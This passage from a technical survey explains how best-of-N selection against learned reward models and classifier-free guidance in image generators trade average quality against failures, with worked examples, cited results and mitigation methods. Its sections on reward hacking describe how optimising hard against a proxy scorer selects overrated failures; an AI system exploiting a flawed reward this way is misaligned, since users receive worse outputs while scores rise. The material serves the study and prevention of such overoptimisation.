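The last step holds because $\log u$ averages $-1/N$ for the highest of N draws. If outputs can tie, the formula gives an upper bound. For N = 16 it gives 2.773 − 0.938, or about 1.84 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). For N = 256 it gives only 4.55 nats.

Because the divergence is an average, its slow growth can make a large N look safer than it is. Best-of-16 makes the highest-scoring outputs 16 times as likely, and best-of-256 makes them 256 times as likely. Failures also become at most N times as likely. If a share $f$ of draws are failures, best-of-N returns a failure with probability at most $1-(1-f)^N$, which is no more than $Nf$. For a failure rate of 0.1% and N = 16, the limit is about 1.6%. This limit holds for any reward model, and is reached when the model scores every failure above every good output.

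Khalaf and colleagues define inference-time reward hacking for any control strength that raises both the average proxy reward and the divergence as it increases. Hacking occurs if, above some threshold, the average true reward is lower than at the threshold while the average proxy reward keeps rising. In the example, this threshold is N = 4. Because the definition uses the average true reward, it does not count the rise in failures between N = 2 and N = 4.

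*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) introduced these curves. Human judgements are expensive, so the experiments use a fixed "gold" reward model as the measure of true quality. The researchers train proxy models on the gold model's preferences, then track the gold score as they optimise the proxy harder. Khalaf and colleagues used the same design with 800 prompts, 12,600 responses to each, and small proxy models. In some runs the gold score rose and then fell. In others the proxy and gold scores conflicted throughout, and the best policy was not to select at all. Because the gold model is also a learned scorer, it may share some of the proxy's errors, in which case the curves understate the damage to real quality.

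In a separate test, Khalaf and colleagues made the proxy agree exactly with true quality except among the top-scoring responses, where higher scores meant lower quality. Even when this reversal affected only the top 5% of responses, a well-chosen softer selection rule achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-N once N reached about 50.

Average true reward can have more than one turning point as N grows, although Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that it has at most one, whatever the true reward. Suppose one output in a thousand in the example were excellent, with a true quality of 100 and a proxy score of 10. Average quality would rise, fall as high-scoring failures were chosen more often, and start to rise again at around N = 150. The theorem holds where quality rises with the score up to some point and falls after it. Otherwise, a tester who finds one peak cannot assume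 it is the only one.

### When wrong answers outscore right ones

For questions with a right answer, best-of-N succeeds only if the highest-scoring correct response beats the highest-scoring wrong one. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) uses this fact to predict when extra samples will hurt. Suppose the scores of correct responses follow a bell curve with mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and those of wrong responses follow one with $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$. The highest of $n$ draws from a bell curve lies at roughly $\mu + \sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$. As $n$ grows, the standard deviations replace the means as the main factor in which group has the highest score.

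A reward model can therefore favour correct responses on average and still choose wrong ones at large N, if the scores of wrong responses are more spread out. Setting the two maxima equal gives the approximate number of samples, $n^{\star}$, at which the wrong responses catch up:

$$\log n^{\star} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\mu_c - \mu_w}{\sigma_w - \sigma_c}\right)^2$$

If the means differ by 1.5 and the standard deviations by 0.5, $n^{\star}$ is about 90. If the means differ by 3, with the same standard deviations, it is about 66 million. Even a 10% error in the first gap, 1.65 instead of 1.5, raises $n^{\star}$ from about 90 to about 230.

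The early and late trends can combine in four ways: steady improvement, steady decline, a rise followed by a fall, or a fall followed by a rise. Testing at N = 2 and N = 4 shows only the early trend. Even when the chance of choosing a wrong response falls toward zero as N grows, it falls only as a power of N, whereas with a perfect check it falls exponentially.

Yano and colleagues scored the responses that Brown and colleagues had collected, 10,000 for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs. Correct responses had higher average scores, but wrong ones often had a larger spread, a combination that leads to reward hacking. The researchers then tried to stop sampling before reward hacking set in, without knowing which responses were correct. Their method fits two bell curves to the scores seen so far and assumes that the one with the higher mean contains the correct responses. After at least 32 draws,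 it stops if the curve with the lower mean is wider and the number of draws has passed the estimated $n^{\star}$.

With the reward model that had the most hacking, this rule beat ordinary best-of-N on the problems where hacking occurred and used far fewer samples. It did not improve accuracy on the other problems. If wrong responses to a prompt have the higher average score, the method labels them as correct, so it can fail on the prompts that most need protection. The theory describes the chance of a correct answer on each problem. With pass/fail outcomes, this also gives the failure rate, but not how severe the failures are.

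### Limiting or softening the selection

The simplest remedy is to reduce N. HedgeTune, a calibration procedure proposed by Khalaf and colleagues, chooses N using a sample of outputs with both proxy and true scores. It converts the proxy scores to ranks, calculates how the average true score would change with N, and picks the N at which that average stops rising. The developer needs the true scores only once, preferably on data kept separate from the final test, so they can come from people or from a judge too expensive to run on every request.

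This procedure is meant to maximize the average true score, so in the example it would give N = 4. A developer who cares more about failures could run the same calibration with a pass/fail label as the true score, which would give N = 2.

Soft best-of-N weakens the selection without reducing N, by picking one of the N outputs at random with probability proportional to $e^{s \times \text{score}}$. At $s = 0$ every output is equally likely, and as $s$ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-N. A related method, Best-of-Poisson, draws a random number of outputs and returns the highest-scoring one. It has one setting to tune, and it comes within 0.007 nats of the lowest divergence possible for the same average proxy reward. True quality may still fall, because this guarantee covers only the proxy.

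Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, explain why N is a poor control. They compare best-of-N with a better policy that produces good outputs more often, and bound the gap in average true quality on a prompt. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound is

$$\frac{C}{N} + \sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's typical error on ordinary draws, and $C$ is larger when the original model rarely produces what the better policy would. The first term shrinks because more draws are more likely to include a good output. The second grows because best-of-N can make an output N times likelier, which multiplies the average squared error by up to N. With quality on a scale from 0 to 1 and a typical error of 0.05, the second term is 0.2 at N = 16 and 1 at N = 400, where the bound says nothing. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in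 which the loss really does grow at this rate.

Their alternative, which they call inference-time pessimism, separates the amount of computation from the strength of selection. The developer sets a caution parameter $\beta$, and the method works as follows:

1. Draw N outputs and score them.
2. Find a cutoff $c$ such that the weights $\max(0, (\text{score} - c)/\beta)$ average 1 over the N outputs. Outputs below the cutoff get zero weight, and above it the weight rises in a straight line.
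3. Go through a batch of candidates in turn, accepting each with probability equal to its weight divided by the largest weight that any score could have.
4. Return the first accepted output. If the method accepts none, it returns one further draw.

In the example, with scores up to 10 and $\beta = 1$, the cutoff is about 4.83 when there are many draws. The weights are 4.17 for a high-scoring failure, 2.17 for a good output, 0.17 for an ordinary one and zero for an obvious failure. Multiplying each weight by the group's share of draws gives the chance of returning an output from that group. The method returns a good output 82.4% of the time and a high-scoring failure 8.3% of the time, and the average quality is 71.5. More draws no longer lower the average, but the 8.3% failure rate is still above the original 7%. Raising $\beta$ to 2 reduces the failure rate to 5.2% and the average quality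 to 69.1.

Huang and colleagues prove that, for a fixed $\beta$ and enough draws, the average true quality on each prompt has a lower bound that does not fall as N grows. This guarantee is stronger than one for a benchmark average, but it still applies only to the average over draws on each prompt.

In their tests, the benefit depended heavily on the reward model. With the weakest one, choosing the highest-scoring of 8,192 answers to school maths problems (best-of-N) cut the accuracy of the small model Phi-3-Mini by 5.6% compared with ordinary sampling, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic method by 12.4%. The pessimistic method scored higher than best-of-N in eight of the 12 combinations of task and reward model, but many of the differences were small enough to be noise. The comparison also favoured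 the pessimistic method, because the researchers used the best value of $\beta$ but kept N at 8,192.

### Adapting the selection to each prompt

When the reward model is reliable, a cautious rule often passes over the best output. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, vary the amount of caution from prompt to prompt. They call the upper tail of the proxy scores heavy when many responses score near the maximum, and light when few do. According to their analysis, caution works better for heavy tails and aggressive selection for light ones.

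The method draws N outputs, scales their scores to run from 0 to 1, and looks at the top $K$, where $K$ is about the square root of N. It estimates the heaviness of the tail as

$$\hat{\kappa} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \log\frac{1 - r_{(K+1)}}{1 - r_{(i)}}$$

where $r_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th highest score. It then sets $\alpha = 1 + \hat{\kappa}/(\hat{\kappa} + \kappa_0)$, where $\kappa_0$ is a reference value such as the median over prompts. Finally, it picks an output at random with odds proportional to

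$$\left[1 + (\alpha - 1)\,\frac{r}{\lambda}\right]^{1/(\alpha-1)}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the overall softness. When $\alpha$ is close to 1 the weights are exponential, as in soft best-of-N. When it is 2 they rise in a straight line, as in the pessimistic method. With $\lambda = 0.1$, an output scoring 1 is about 148 times as likely to win as one scoring 0.5 under exponential weights, 2.9 times at $\alpha = 1.5$, and 1.8 times at $\alpha = 2$.

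Hsu and colleagues tested this on maths, multiple-choice questions and general instructions, with up to 1,024 draws per prompt. Best-of-N and soft best-of-N improved and then declined, while the pessimistic method levelled off early. Best-of-Tails generally reached a higher peak than the pessimistic method and avoided the decline. The theory behind it bounds the loss in average true quality for each prompt, which gives no specific guarantee about the worst outputs.

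The main weakness is that the shape of the proxy score distribution does not show which high scores are deserved. The distribution can have the same heavy tail whether a prompt has many excellent answers or many overrated ones. Yano and colleagues point out that best-of-N can keep improving on a heavy-tailed prompt if most of the top-scoring responses are correct. Hsu and colleagues add that the tail estimate is noisy with fewer than about 50 draws, and that scores that fall into several clusters can make it inaccurate.

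### Judging by win rate

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, dispute the case against best-of-N. They argue that in open-ended tasks, nobody observes a response's true quality as a number. People only say which of two responses they prefer, and developers train reward models on these choices. Sriraman and Block therefore judge a method by its win rate, the chance that its output is better than a new sample from the original model, with ties counting as half a win.

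Sriraman and Block measure the reward model's error as the share of pairs of ordinary outputs that it ranks wrongly. If it misranks 1% of pairs, the true win rate of best-of-16 can be at most 16 percentage points below the win rate measured with the reward model. They prove that best-of-N with a well-chosen N achieves the best possible win-rate guarantee, up to a logarithmic factor, though too large an N still causes reward hacking. They also construct cases where the pessimistic method does far worse on win rate.

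The two sets of results are compatible because they use different measures. Huang and colleagues argue against best-of-N with cases that involve rare outputs with very large differences in quality. Such outputs greatly affect the average but hardly affect the win rate, where a harmful answer and a slightly clumsy one each count as one loss. In the four-group example, the best N is 2 for the failure rate, 4 for the average and 6 for the win rate. At N = 6, the win rate is about 70%, and 11% of returned outputs are failures.

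Sriraman and Block also offer a method whose guarantee does not get worse as N grows. It draws N outputs and returns a random one from the top $1/M$ of them by score. However large N is, no output becomes more than about M times as likely as it was originally. The guarantee again concerns the win rate, but this limit also keeps the failure rate to at most about M times its original value.

The table applies the methods to the four-group example, with very large N except where stated.

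| Method | Average true quality | Failures returned |
|---|---|---|
| Single draw | 63.4 | 7.0% |
| Best-of-2 | 69.5 | 4.2% |
| Best-of-4 | 71.2 | 7.8% |
| Soft best-of-N, $s = 0.5$ | 66.6 | 8.9% |
| Pessimistic, $\beta = 1$ | 71.5 | 8.3% |
| Pessimistic, $\beta = 2$ | 69.1 | 5.2% |
| Random choice from the top 10% | 64.0 | 20.0% |
| Random choice from the top 40% | 76.0 | 5.0% |
| Random choice from the top 95% | 66.7 | 2.1% |

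The ranking depends on invented numbers, and keeping the top 40% does well because the good outputs begin exactly at that cutoff. In the more instructive last row, discarding only the lowest-scoring 5% removes the obvious failures and barely increases the share of high-scoring outputs. If a reward model recognises bad outputs more reliably than the best ones, rejecting low-scoring outputs may protect users better than selecting high-scoring ones.

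### Searching for better images

The problem is easier to see in image generators, because researchers can choose images by one score and check them with others. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried many starting noises for each prompt and kept the image that a verifier scored highest. Their verifiers included an aesthetic score, which predicts how people would rate an image's appearance regardless of the prompt; CLIPScore, which measures how well the image matches the prompt; and ImageReward, which predicts people's overall preference. They call it "verifier hacking" when a search exploits a verifier's biases.

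Riise, Kaya and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling*, repeated the comparison with Infinity-2B, which builds an image in 13 stages from coarse to fine. Their strongest method, beam search, tries several continuations at each stage, scores the finished image each one leads to, and continues from the best few. Both studies used the 200 prompts in the DrawBench benchmark.

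| Model and search | Score used to choose | Aesthetic | CLIPScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev, no search | none | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| FLUX.1-dev, 96 images | Aesthetic | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| FLUX.1-dev, 96 images | CLIPScore | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 |
| FLUX.1-dev, 96 images | Average rank on all three | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 |
| Infinity-2B, no search | none | 6.06 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
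| Infinity-2B, beam search, 390 images | Aesthetic | 7.75 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Infinity-2B, beam search, 390 images | CLIPScore | 5.86 | 0.86 | 1.16 |
| Infinity-2B, beam search, 390 images | Average rank on all three | 6.92 | 0.79 | 1.50 |

In both models, choosing images by appearance lowered the match to the prompt, and choosing by prompt match lowered the aesthetic score. These losses were small compared with the gains. A separate language model graded the FLUX images on several qualities and gave higher grades to the results of every search than to images made without search, even for the two searches that had exploited a narrow score. The average grade was 84.3 without search, 86.0 with the aesthetic score and 88.2 with the combined ranking.

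A combined ranking can do worse than one of its component scores. On a second benchmark, which tests whether images show the requested colours, shapes and arrangements, Ma and colleagues got better results in all six categories from ImageReward alone than from the combination. They attribute this to the aesthetic score in the combination. Choosing by that score alone cut accuracy on textures from 0.63 to 0.58, and Riise and colleagues found a similar fall, from 0.61 to 0.58. The two studies' results differ on spatial arrangement, where aesthetic selection slightly raised the benchmark score for FLUX and slightly lowered it for Infinity-2B.

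A verifier must also be able to detect the failure in question. When Riise and colleagues used ImageReward to choose the best of 195 images, spatial accuracy rose only from 0.26 to 0.27. It reached 0.36 when they used a larger vision-language model as the verifier.

Some damage is visible only when many images are compared. In a test on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, Ma and colleagues kept the generated images that a classifier most confidently assigned to the requested category. The images became easier to recognise but much less varied, because the classifier scores each image separately and does not penalise near copies.

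Both studies report only averages over prompts, so a fall of 0.02 in CLIPScore could be spread evenly or concentrated in a few badly mismatched images.

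## Guidance strength in image generation

Best-of-N chooses among finished images, whereas guidance changes an image during sampling. Stronger guidance prevents some kinds of bad image but creates others, and the scores researchers usually report do not separate the two effects.

### The guidance formula

Many clean pictures could lie behind the same noisy one, so training teaches a diffusion model to predict their average at each step. Backour, Lukoianov and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance as Variance Matching*, write the guided prediction as

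$$D_w(x) = D_0(x) + w\,[D_1(x) - D_0(x)]$$

Here $x$ is the noisy picture, $D_1(x)$ is the prediction with the prompt, $D_0(x)$ is the prediction without it, and $w$ is the guidance scale, or strength. The difference in brackets is the prompt's effect on the prediction. At $w = 0$ the sampler ignores the prompt, at $w = 1$ it uses the model's ordinary prediction for the prompt, and above 1 it exaggerates the prompt's effect. The published setting is 7.5 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older open model, and 4.5 for the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Some papers use $w - 1$ as the strength, so their 2 is 3 in this formula. The method is usually called classifier-free guidance, because one network makes both predictions and the sampler needs no separate image classifier.

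### A one-dimensional example

Suppose each image is a single number, and outputs are normally distributed, with density $q$ (mean 0, variance 2) without a prompt and density $p$ (mean 1, variance 1) with one. In the simplest account, guidance combines the two into a new density proportional to $p(x)^w q(x)^{1-w}$.

For normal distributions, the weights apply to the inverse variances. At $w = 3$ the new inverse variance is 3/1 − 2/2 = 2, so the variance is 0.5. The mean is (3 × 1/1 − 2 × 0/2) / 2 = 1.5, which is above the correct mean of 1. The outputs also vary less than they should for the prompt.

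Real samplers do not draw from exactly this distribution. Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, derive the actual distribution for a common deterministic sampler, in which the starting noise fully determines the image. At any one noise level, the guided step has the direction that the weighted distribution requires. But removing noise from the weighted distribution at one level does not produce the weighted distribution at the next, so the sampler ends up with a different distribution. Its density is the weighted one multiplied by $e^{-w(w-1)A/2}$, where $A$ is the total squared disagreement between the directions with and without the prompt along the path to that output. Outputs with a lot of disagreement are therefore rarer than under the weighted distribution.

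In the one-dimensional example, the sampler's equation has an exact solution if the predictions are perfect and the steps are very small. The table compares this solution with the weighted distribution and counts failures, defined here as outputs more than 1.5 from the correct mean. Outputs below −0.5 don't reflect the prompt, and those above 2.5 exaggerate it.

| Strength | Weighted distribution: mean, variance | Sampler: mean, variance | Ignore the prompt | Overdo it |
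|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 1.33, 0.67 | 1.62, 0.50 | 0.1% | 10.7% |
| 3 | 1.50, 0.50 | 2.00, 0.25 | under 0.1% | 15.9% |
| 7 | 1.75, 0.25 | 2.40, 0.02 | under 0.1% | 21.2% |

The sampler overshoots further and loses more variety than expected from the weighted distribution. The total failure rate falls from about 13% to 11% at strength 2, then rises to 16% and 21% at higher strengths. A tester who counted only ignored prompts would wrongly conclude that guidance had fixed the problem.

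### What FID, precision, recall and prompt scores measure

The standard score for image generators is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). A recognition network turns every real and generated image into a list of numbers. The tester summarises each set by its mean and covariance and calculates the distance between the summaries, so a lower score is better. With one number per image, FID is

$$(\mu_{\text{real}} - \mu_{\text{gen}})^2 + (\sigma_{\text{real}} - \sigma_{\text{gen}})^2$$

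where $\mu$ is the mean and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of each set. Any generator with the right mean and spread gets a perfect zero. Suppose the real images follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A generator could draw 98% of its outputs from a narrower distribution with variance 0.51 and put 1% at −5 and 1% at +5. Its FID would be zero, although one output in fifty lies five standard deviations from the centre.

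Precision is the share of generated images that fall within the region of the network's feature space that real images occupy. Recall is the share of real images that fall within the region that generated images occupy, so it measures coverage. One minus precision is not a failure rate, because a generator can score higher than real photographs by keeping to typical pictures. *Images Speak Louder Than Scores* (Shao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports a precision of 0.75 for real photographs and 0.83 for images from DiT-XL/2, a generator that makes pictures of a requested category. If one minus precision were a failure rate, a quarter of the real photographs would count as failures.

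Prompt-alignment scores such as CLIPScore compare a numerical summary of the image with one of the text. They can be applied to single images, but researchers usually report the average. A garish or distorted picture can also still match its prompt. In *HPSv3* (2025), CLIP's correlation with human rankings was 0.30, compared with 0.87 for HPSv2, a score trained on human preferences. In *Exposing Blindspots* (2025), models edited images of cultural subjects five times in a row, and average CLIPScore rose from 3.0 to 3.2 while human ratings of quality fell by 44%.

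The best guidance strength also differs widely between these scores. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Backour and colleagues found the best recall at strength 1 (the lowest they tried), the best FID at 1.6, the best precision at 3.5 or 4.1 depending on the recognition network, and the best CLIP score at 11.5.

### Fewer outliers, less variety

*Variational Optimal Control for Diffusion Guidance* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested guidance on points in a plane, where outliers are easy to see. The real points lie along the branches of a tree, and the model has to produce points from one class. Without guidance, some of its points land outside the branches or on branches of another class.

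| Test | Strength | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes | 1 | 0.895 | 0.999 |
| Two classes | 4 | 0.911 | 0.876 |
| Three classes | 1 | 0.919 | 0.997 |
| Three classes | 4 | 0.939 | 0.779 |

Guidance reduced outliers slightly, but most remained. The share of generated points outside the real region fell from 10.5% to 8.9% in the first test and from 8.1% to 6.1% in the second. The share of real points outside the generated region rose from almost nothing to 12% and 22%, as the outer parts of the branches disappeared. Precision is closer to a failure count here than it is for photographs, because a point off the branches is an error. But the experiment compares whole sets of points, so it does not show which outliers guidance moved back onto a branch.

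Wang and colleagues' own method, which adjusts guidance according to how sensitive the model's prediction is to changes in the noisy image, kept recall at 0.957 and 0.933 with slightly higher precision. On ImageNet photographs it improved DiT-XL/2's FID from 2.27 to 2.04, but precision fell from 0.829 to 0.756. This is close to the 0.75 of real photographs, so the drop does not necessarily mean more bad images, and FID alone cannot show whether there were more.

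Guidance can reduce variety even when the model is perfect. Jiang and Ma placed ten possible outputs on a circle and had the prompt make four neighbouring ones twice as likely as the rest. They used exact predictions, so every error came from guidance. The four should have appeared equally often, but at strength 3 the rarest appeared about two thirds as often as the most common, and at strength 9 only a tenth as often. In *Initialization is Half the Battle*, Li, Liu and Kawaguchi (2026) get more varied images by choosing starting noise on which the prompt has a weaker initial effect.

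### Oversaturation and other new faults

Jiang and Ma also measured what happens in three versions of Stable Diffusion as strength increases. They generated one image for each of 1,000 photo captions, using only eight denoising steps. For variety, they drew 16 images for each of 100 captions and calculated the Vendi score, roughly the number of clearly different images among the 16. The results for version 1.5 were:

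| Strength | 3 | 7 | 11 | 15 | 19 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour saturation (photographs: 0.33) | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| CLIP score | 30.2 | 31.3 | 31.4 | 31.3 | 31.0 | 30.6 |
| FID | 74.4 | 67.7 | 68.7 | 71.6 | 74.9 | 82.3 |
| Variety (of 16) | 6.5 | 5.4 | 5.2 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 5.7 |

FID is much higher with 1,000 images than with the usual 50,000, so these values should be compared only with each other. As guidance strength increases, FID and CLIP score improve at first and then get worse, while saturation rises throughout.

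Jiang and Ma attribute the apparent recovery in variety above strength 11 to distortion, since broken images differ from one another in unwanted ways. At strength 23, using 32 steps instead of eight reduced variety from 5.7 to 4.5 and raised the average ImageReward, the preference score described earlier, from −0.33 to 0.29. Saturation barely changed, from 0.47 to 0.45. Too few steps therefore caused much of the visible damage at high strength, but not the excess colour.

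Average saturation is a poor guide to how many images are spoiled, because a set that matches photographs on average can still contain many images that are too vivid and many that are too dull. In Stable Diffusion XL, a larger model, average saturation stayed below that of photographs at guidance strengths up to 19, but ImageReward fell from 0.21 at strength 7 to −0.38 at strength 19.

Scores trained on human preferences can fail to reveal the damage caused by high guidance strength. *Guidance Matters* (2026) tested Stable Diffusion XL at strengths from 5.5 to 20 with 50 steps. All but two of its scores kept rising across that range, even as images became oversaturated and developed artefacts. For a picture of an astronaut riding a horse, the HPSv2 score rose from 31.5 to 32.6. The paper attributes this pattern to people's tendency to choose colourful pictures, which leads models trained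 on their choices to give higher scores to strong colour. A new guidance method can therefore appear to improve quality when it only has the same effect as raising the strength.

*CACFG* (Collins, Vice and colleagues, 2026) looks for the cause in the sampling path. Stable Diffusion works on compressed images, and training the compressor pushes them towards a standard bell curve. If they followed it exactly, 95% would lie within a known distance of the origin. At guidance strength 7.5, 40% of guided sampling paths went beyond that distance at some point.

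This is a count of paths, and a path that crosses the bound can still end in a good image. The bell curve is also only an approximation. Testing whether crossing the bound predicts bad images would require comparing fault rates between images whose paths crossed it and images whose paths did not. Collins and colleagues instead pull any prediction beyond the bound back to it and compare whole sets of images. At moderate to high strengths, this improved FID, coverage and several measures of natural appearance, and kept saturation roughly constant. HPSv2 scores fell, which they attribute to the metric giving higher scores to saturated images. These results support a gain for the set as a whole, but they don't show how many bad images the method repaired.

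### Changing the strength during sampling

A guidance schedule varies the strength from step to step. Jiang and Ma argue for one on the grounds that the noise rate is about 200 times higher at the start of sampling than at the end. Constant guidance therefore has most of its effect early on, when the sampler settles the layout and colours. Their schedule is

$$w(t) = 1 + C\,(\bar{w} - 1)\,\frac{(1-\bar{\alpha}_t)\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}}{\beta(t)}$$

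where $\bar{w}$ is the nominal strength, $\beta(t)$ is the noise rate and $\bar{\alpha}_t$ runs from nearly 0 for pure noise to 1 for a clean picture. Dividing by $\beta(t)$ evens out the effect over time. The factor $\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}$ favours steps at which some of the picture is already visible, and $1-\bar{\alpha}_t$ reduces guidance at the very end, where prediction errors do more damage. The constant $C$ keeps the total amount of guidance the same. The result is strong guidance in the middle and little at either end.

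At strength 23 in version 1.5, the schedule reduced saturation from 0.47 to 0.33 and FID from 82.3 to 74.5. At strength 7, FID was almost the same as with constant guidance, and variety was slightly higher (5.7 versus 5.4). The schedule therefore makes strong guidance less harmful on average. Jiang and Ma used the same prompts and seeds for their example pictures, but their scores are averages over each set, so a few images could still fail badly.

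An older schedule, interval guidance, applies guidance only in a middle range of noise levels. It did badly in Jiang and Ma's test, with an FID of 110.9 at strength 23, but improved FID from 20.6 to 15.8 in Backour and colleagues' test on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Besides using different models, the tests set guidance strength differently. Jiang and Ma raised the strength inside the interval to keep the total the same, whereas Backour and colleagues left it at 4.5 and so applied less guidance overall. Anyone comparing schedules needs to report whether they kept the total the same.

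### Better FID from worse predictions

Backour and colleagues found that guidance generally makes each prediction less accurate, contrary to what one would expect. They added noise to real images and measured how far the prediction was from the original. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the strength with the smallest squared error was below 1 at every step except the first. At the published strength of 4.5, the error was higher than without guidance at every step, by up to four times. Because the error is a quadratic function of strength, even raising the strength from 1 (no guidance) to 1.6, where FID is best, must make the prediction worse at every step except the first.

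One possible explanation for the gain is that guidance restores variation missing from the model's predictions. Each prediction is an average of many possible pictures, which is smoother than any one of them, so the predictions vary less than real images do. Guidance corrects this by exaggerating the difference between two imperfect predictions. The variance of the guided predictions matches that of real images at a strength of 7.44 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, close to the published 7.5, and at 4.14 for version 3.5 Medium.

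Backour and colleagues explain why guidance adds detail to each picture while making the set more uniform. Similar noisy pictures get similar errors, and guidance amplifies the shared error, pushing them all towards the same result.

Forty-one people also compared pairs of images made from the same caption and starting noise, casting 1,458 votes in total. The table sorts the seven settings by FID. The ratings use the chess Elo scale and have margins of error of about 40 points.

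| Setting | FID (lower is better) | Human rating (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant 1.6, tuned for FID | 13.40 | 874 |
| Schedule rising in a straight line | 13.91 | 959 |
| Constant 2.4, tuned for a newer version of FID | 15.60 | 985 |
| Interval schedule | 15.80 | 992 |
| Schedule peaking in the middle | 19.88 | 1054 |
| Variance-matched schedule | 20.13 | 1088 |
| Variance-matched constant, 4.14 | 20.15 | 1048 |

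Apart from the last two rows, the order by FID is exactly the reverse of the order by human rating. The Elo gap between the constants at the top and bottom means that people would choose the image made at 4.14 about 73% of the time.

Both rankings could be right, because FID gets worse when a set of images loses variety, and a person comparing two single images cannot see that loss. The study was informal and covered one model. Its votes, like other win rates, provide little information about the worst images.

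### Weak image classes under a good FID

A model with a good overall FID can still produce poor images for whole classes. Shao and colleagues generated 50 images for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and rated them with Q-Align, a language model trained to judge image quality. DiT-XL/2 has an FID of 2.27, close to the 1.78 of real photographs, but its average quality score was 2.30, compared with 2.60 for the photographs. Images looked natural in some classes, where the average was above 2.5, but were often blurred or distorted in others, where it was below 2.0. Many of the failures in the low-scoring classes are probably systematic.

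Adjusting the guidance strength did not bring espresso makers, the one weak class that Shao and colleagues examined closely, up to the level of photographs. Photographs scored 2.77, while generated images scored 2.03 without guidance, 2.12 at the best strength (1.3), 1.92 at strength 3 and 1.54 at strength 5. With 50 images per setting, the small differences near the peak may be noise, but the gap between generated images and photographs is much too large to be. Shao and colleagues noticed that guidance removed confusing and irrelevant images but produced many more in a blurry style that is rare in the training photographs, so in this class it seems to have replaced varied failures with a recurring one.

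Their remedy, FaME, uses past failures as negative guidance. It works as follows:

1. Generate a batch of images, score them with Q-Align and pick out the worst.
2. Store the model's predictions along the sampling paths that led to them.
3. When generating a new image, subtract a small multiple of a stored prediction at each of the later steps.

With a multiplier $f$, the new prediction is

$$(w+f)\,D_1(x) + (1-w)\,D_0(x) - f\,D_1(x_{\text{fail}})$$

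where $x_{\text{fail}}$ is the noisy picture at the same stage of a failed path. By default, $w$ is 1.5 and $f$ is 0.02, and the sampler chooses at random from eight failed paths that serve every class.

FaME raised DiT-XL/2's average quality score from 2.30 to 2.52 and slightly improved FID. The score for images of espresso makers rose to 2.43. Q-Align was used both to select the failures and to score the results, so part of the gain could reflect its biases. Scores from a second quality model not used in the selection also rose, from 0.59 to 0.63, so this is less of a concern.

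It is less clear that FaME works by steering away from failures. When generating espresso makers, storing failed espresso makers gave 2.46, hardly better than the 2.43 from storing eight failures of any class. This small difference would make sense if subtracting almost any stored prediction sharpened the image slightly. A suitable control would be to store eight paths chosen at random, or eight that led to good images, much as tests of activation steering use random vectors.

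Shao and colleagues report an average over all images and a case study of one weak class, espresso makers. The average could have risen because good images became sharper, because bad ones recovered, or both. The case study is evidence that the weak class improved, but it doesn't show how many images were repaired.

### Counting repaired images at different strengths

Several of these studies already generated images from the same prompt and starting noise under different settings. A repair test only needs to add a pass/fail label for each image, preferably one for each kind of fault (prompt ignored, object distorted, colours oversaturated). The tester can then count how many images a change in guidance strength fixed, how many it broke, and how many still failed but in a different way.

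Even when two guidance strengths are compared from the same starting noise, a failed image may improve by chance, because any change in strength sends the sampler along a different path. The control therefore needs to rerun both the failures and the successes at the original strength with new noise. With a deterministic sampler, reusing the old noise would only reproduce the same images.

A tester who runs each prompt from several starting noises can also look for repairs of systematic failures. If a prompt fails from every noise at strength 3 but succeeds from most of them at strength 7, that is good evidence of repair. Prompts that succeed at 3 and fail from every noise at 7 are equally important to count, and could justify using the higher strength only where a system predicts a failure.

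## Comparing methods and choosing a control strength

After running an intervention at several strengths, a tester can plot its operating curve and use it to choose a strength or compare methods. Both uses have pitfalls, because strength scales differ between methods and the best of many noisy results usually looks better than it is.

### Reading an operating curve

The curve should include a point with the intervention switched off, since every gain or loss is a change from that point. "Off" means a coefficient of 0 for steering, N = 1 for best-of-N, and a scale of 1 in the guidance formula given earlier. At each strength, the tester runs the same prompts and records the mean, the tail and the non-target metrics, with an interval for each. Suppose four strengths give these results, where 0 means off:

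| Strength | Mean | Mean of the worst 5% | Non-target score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 20 | 80 |
| 1 | 74 | 26 | 80 |
| 2 | 77 | 24 | 78 |
| 3 | 78 | 15 | 71 |

The mean rises with each increase in strength, so choosing by the mean alone would lead to strength 3, where the worst 5% of outputs are worse than with no intervention. The mean rises between strengths 2 and 3 because the other 95% of outputs gain about 1.5 points on average, which outweighs the nine-point fall in the worst 5%.

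The right setting depends on what the system is for:

| Requirement | Strength to use |
|---|---|
| Highest mean, with no other condition | 3 |
| Highest mean, with the worst 5% averaging at least 20 | 2 |
| Highest mean, with no loss on the non-target score | 1 |
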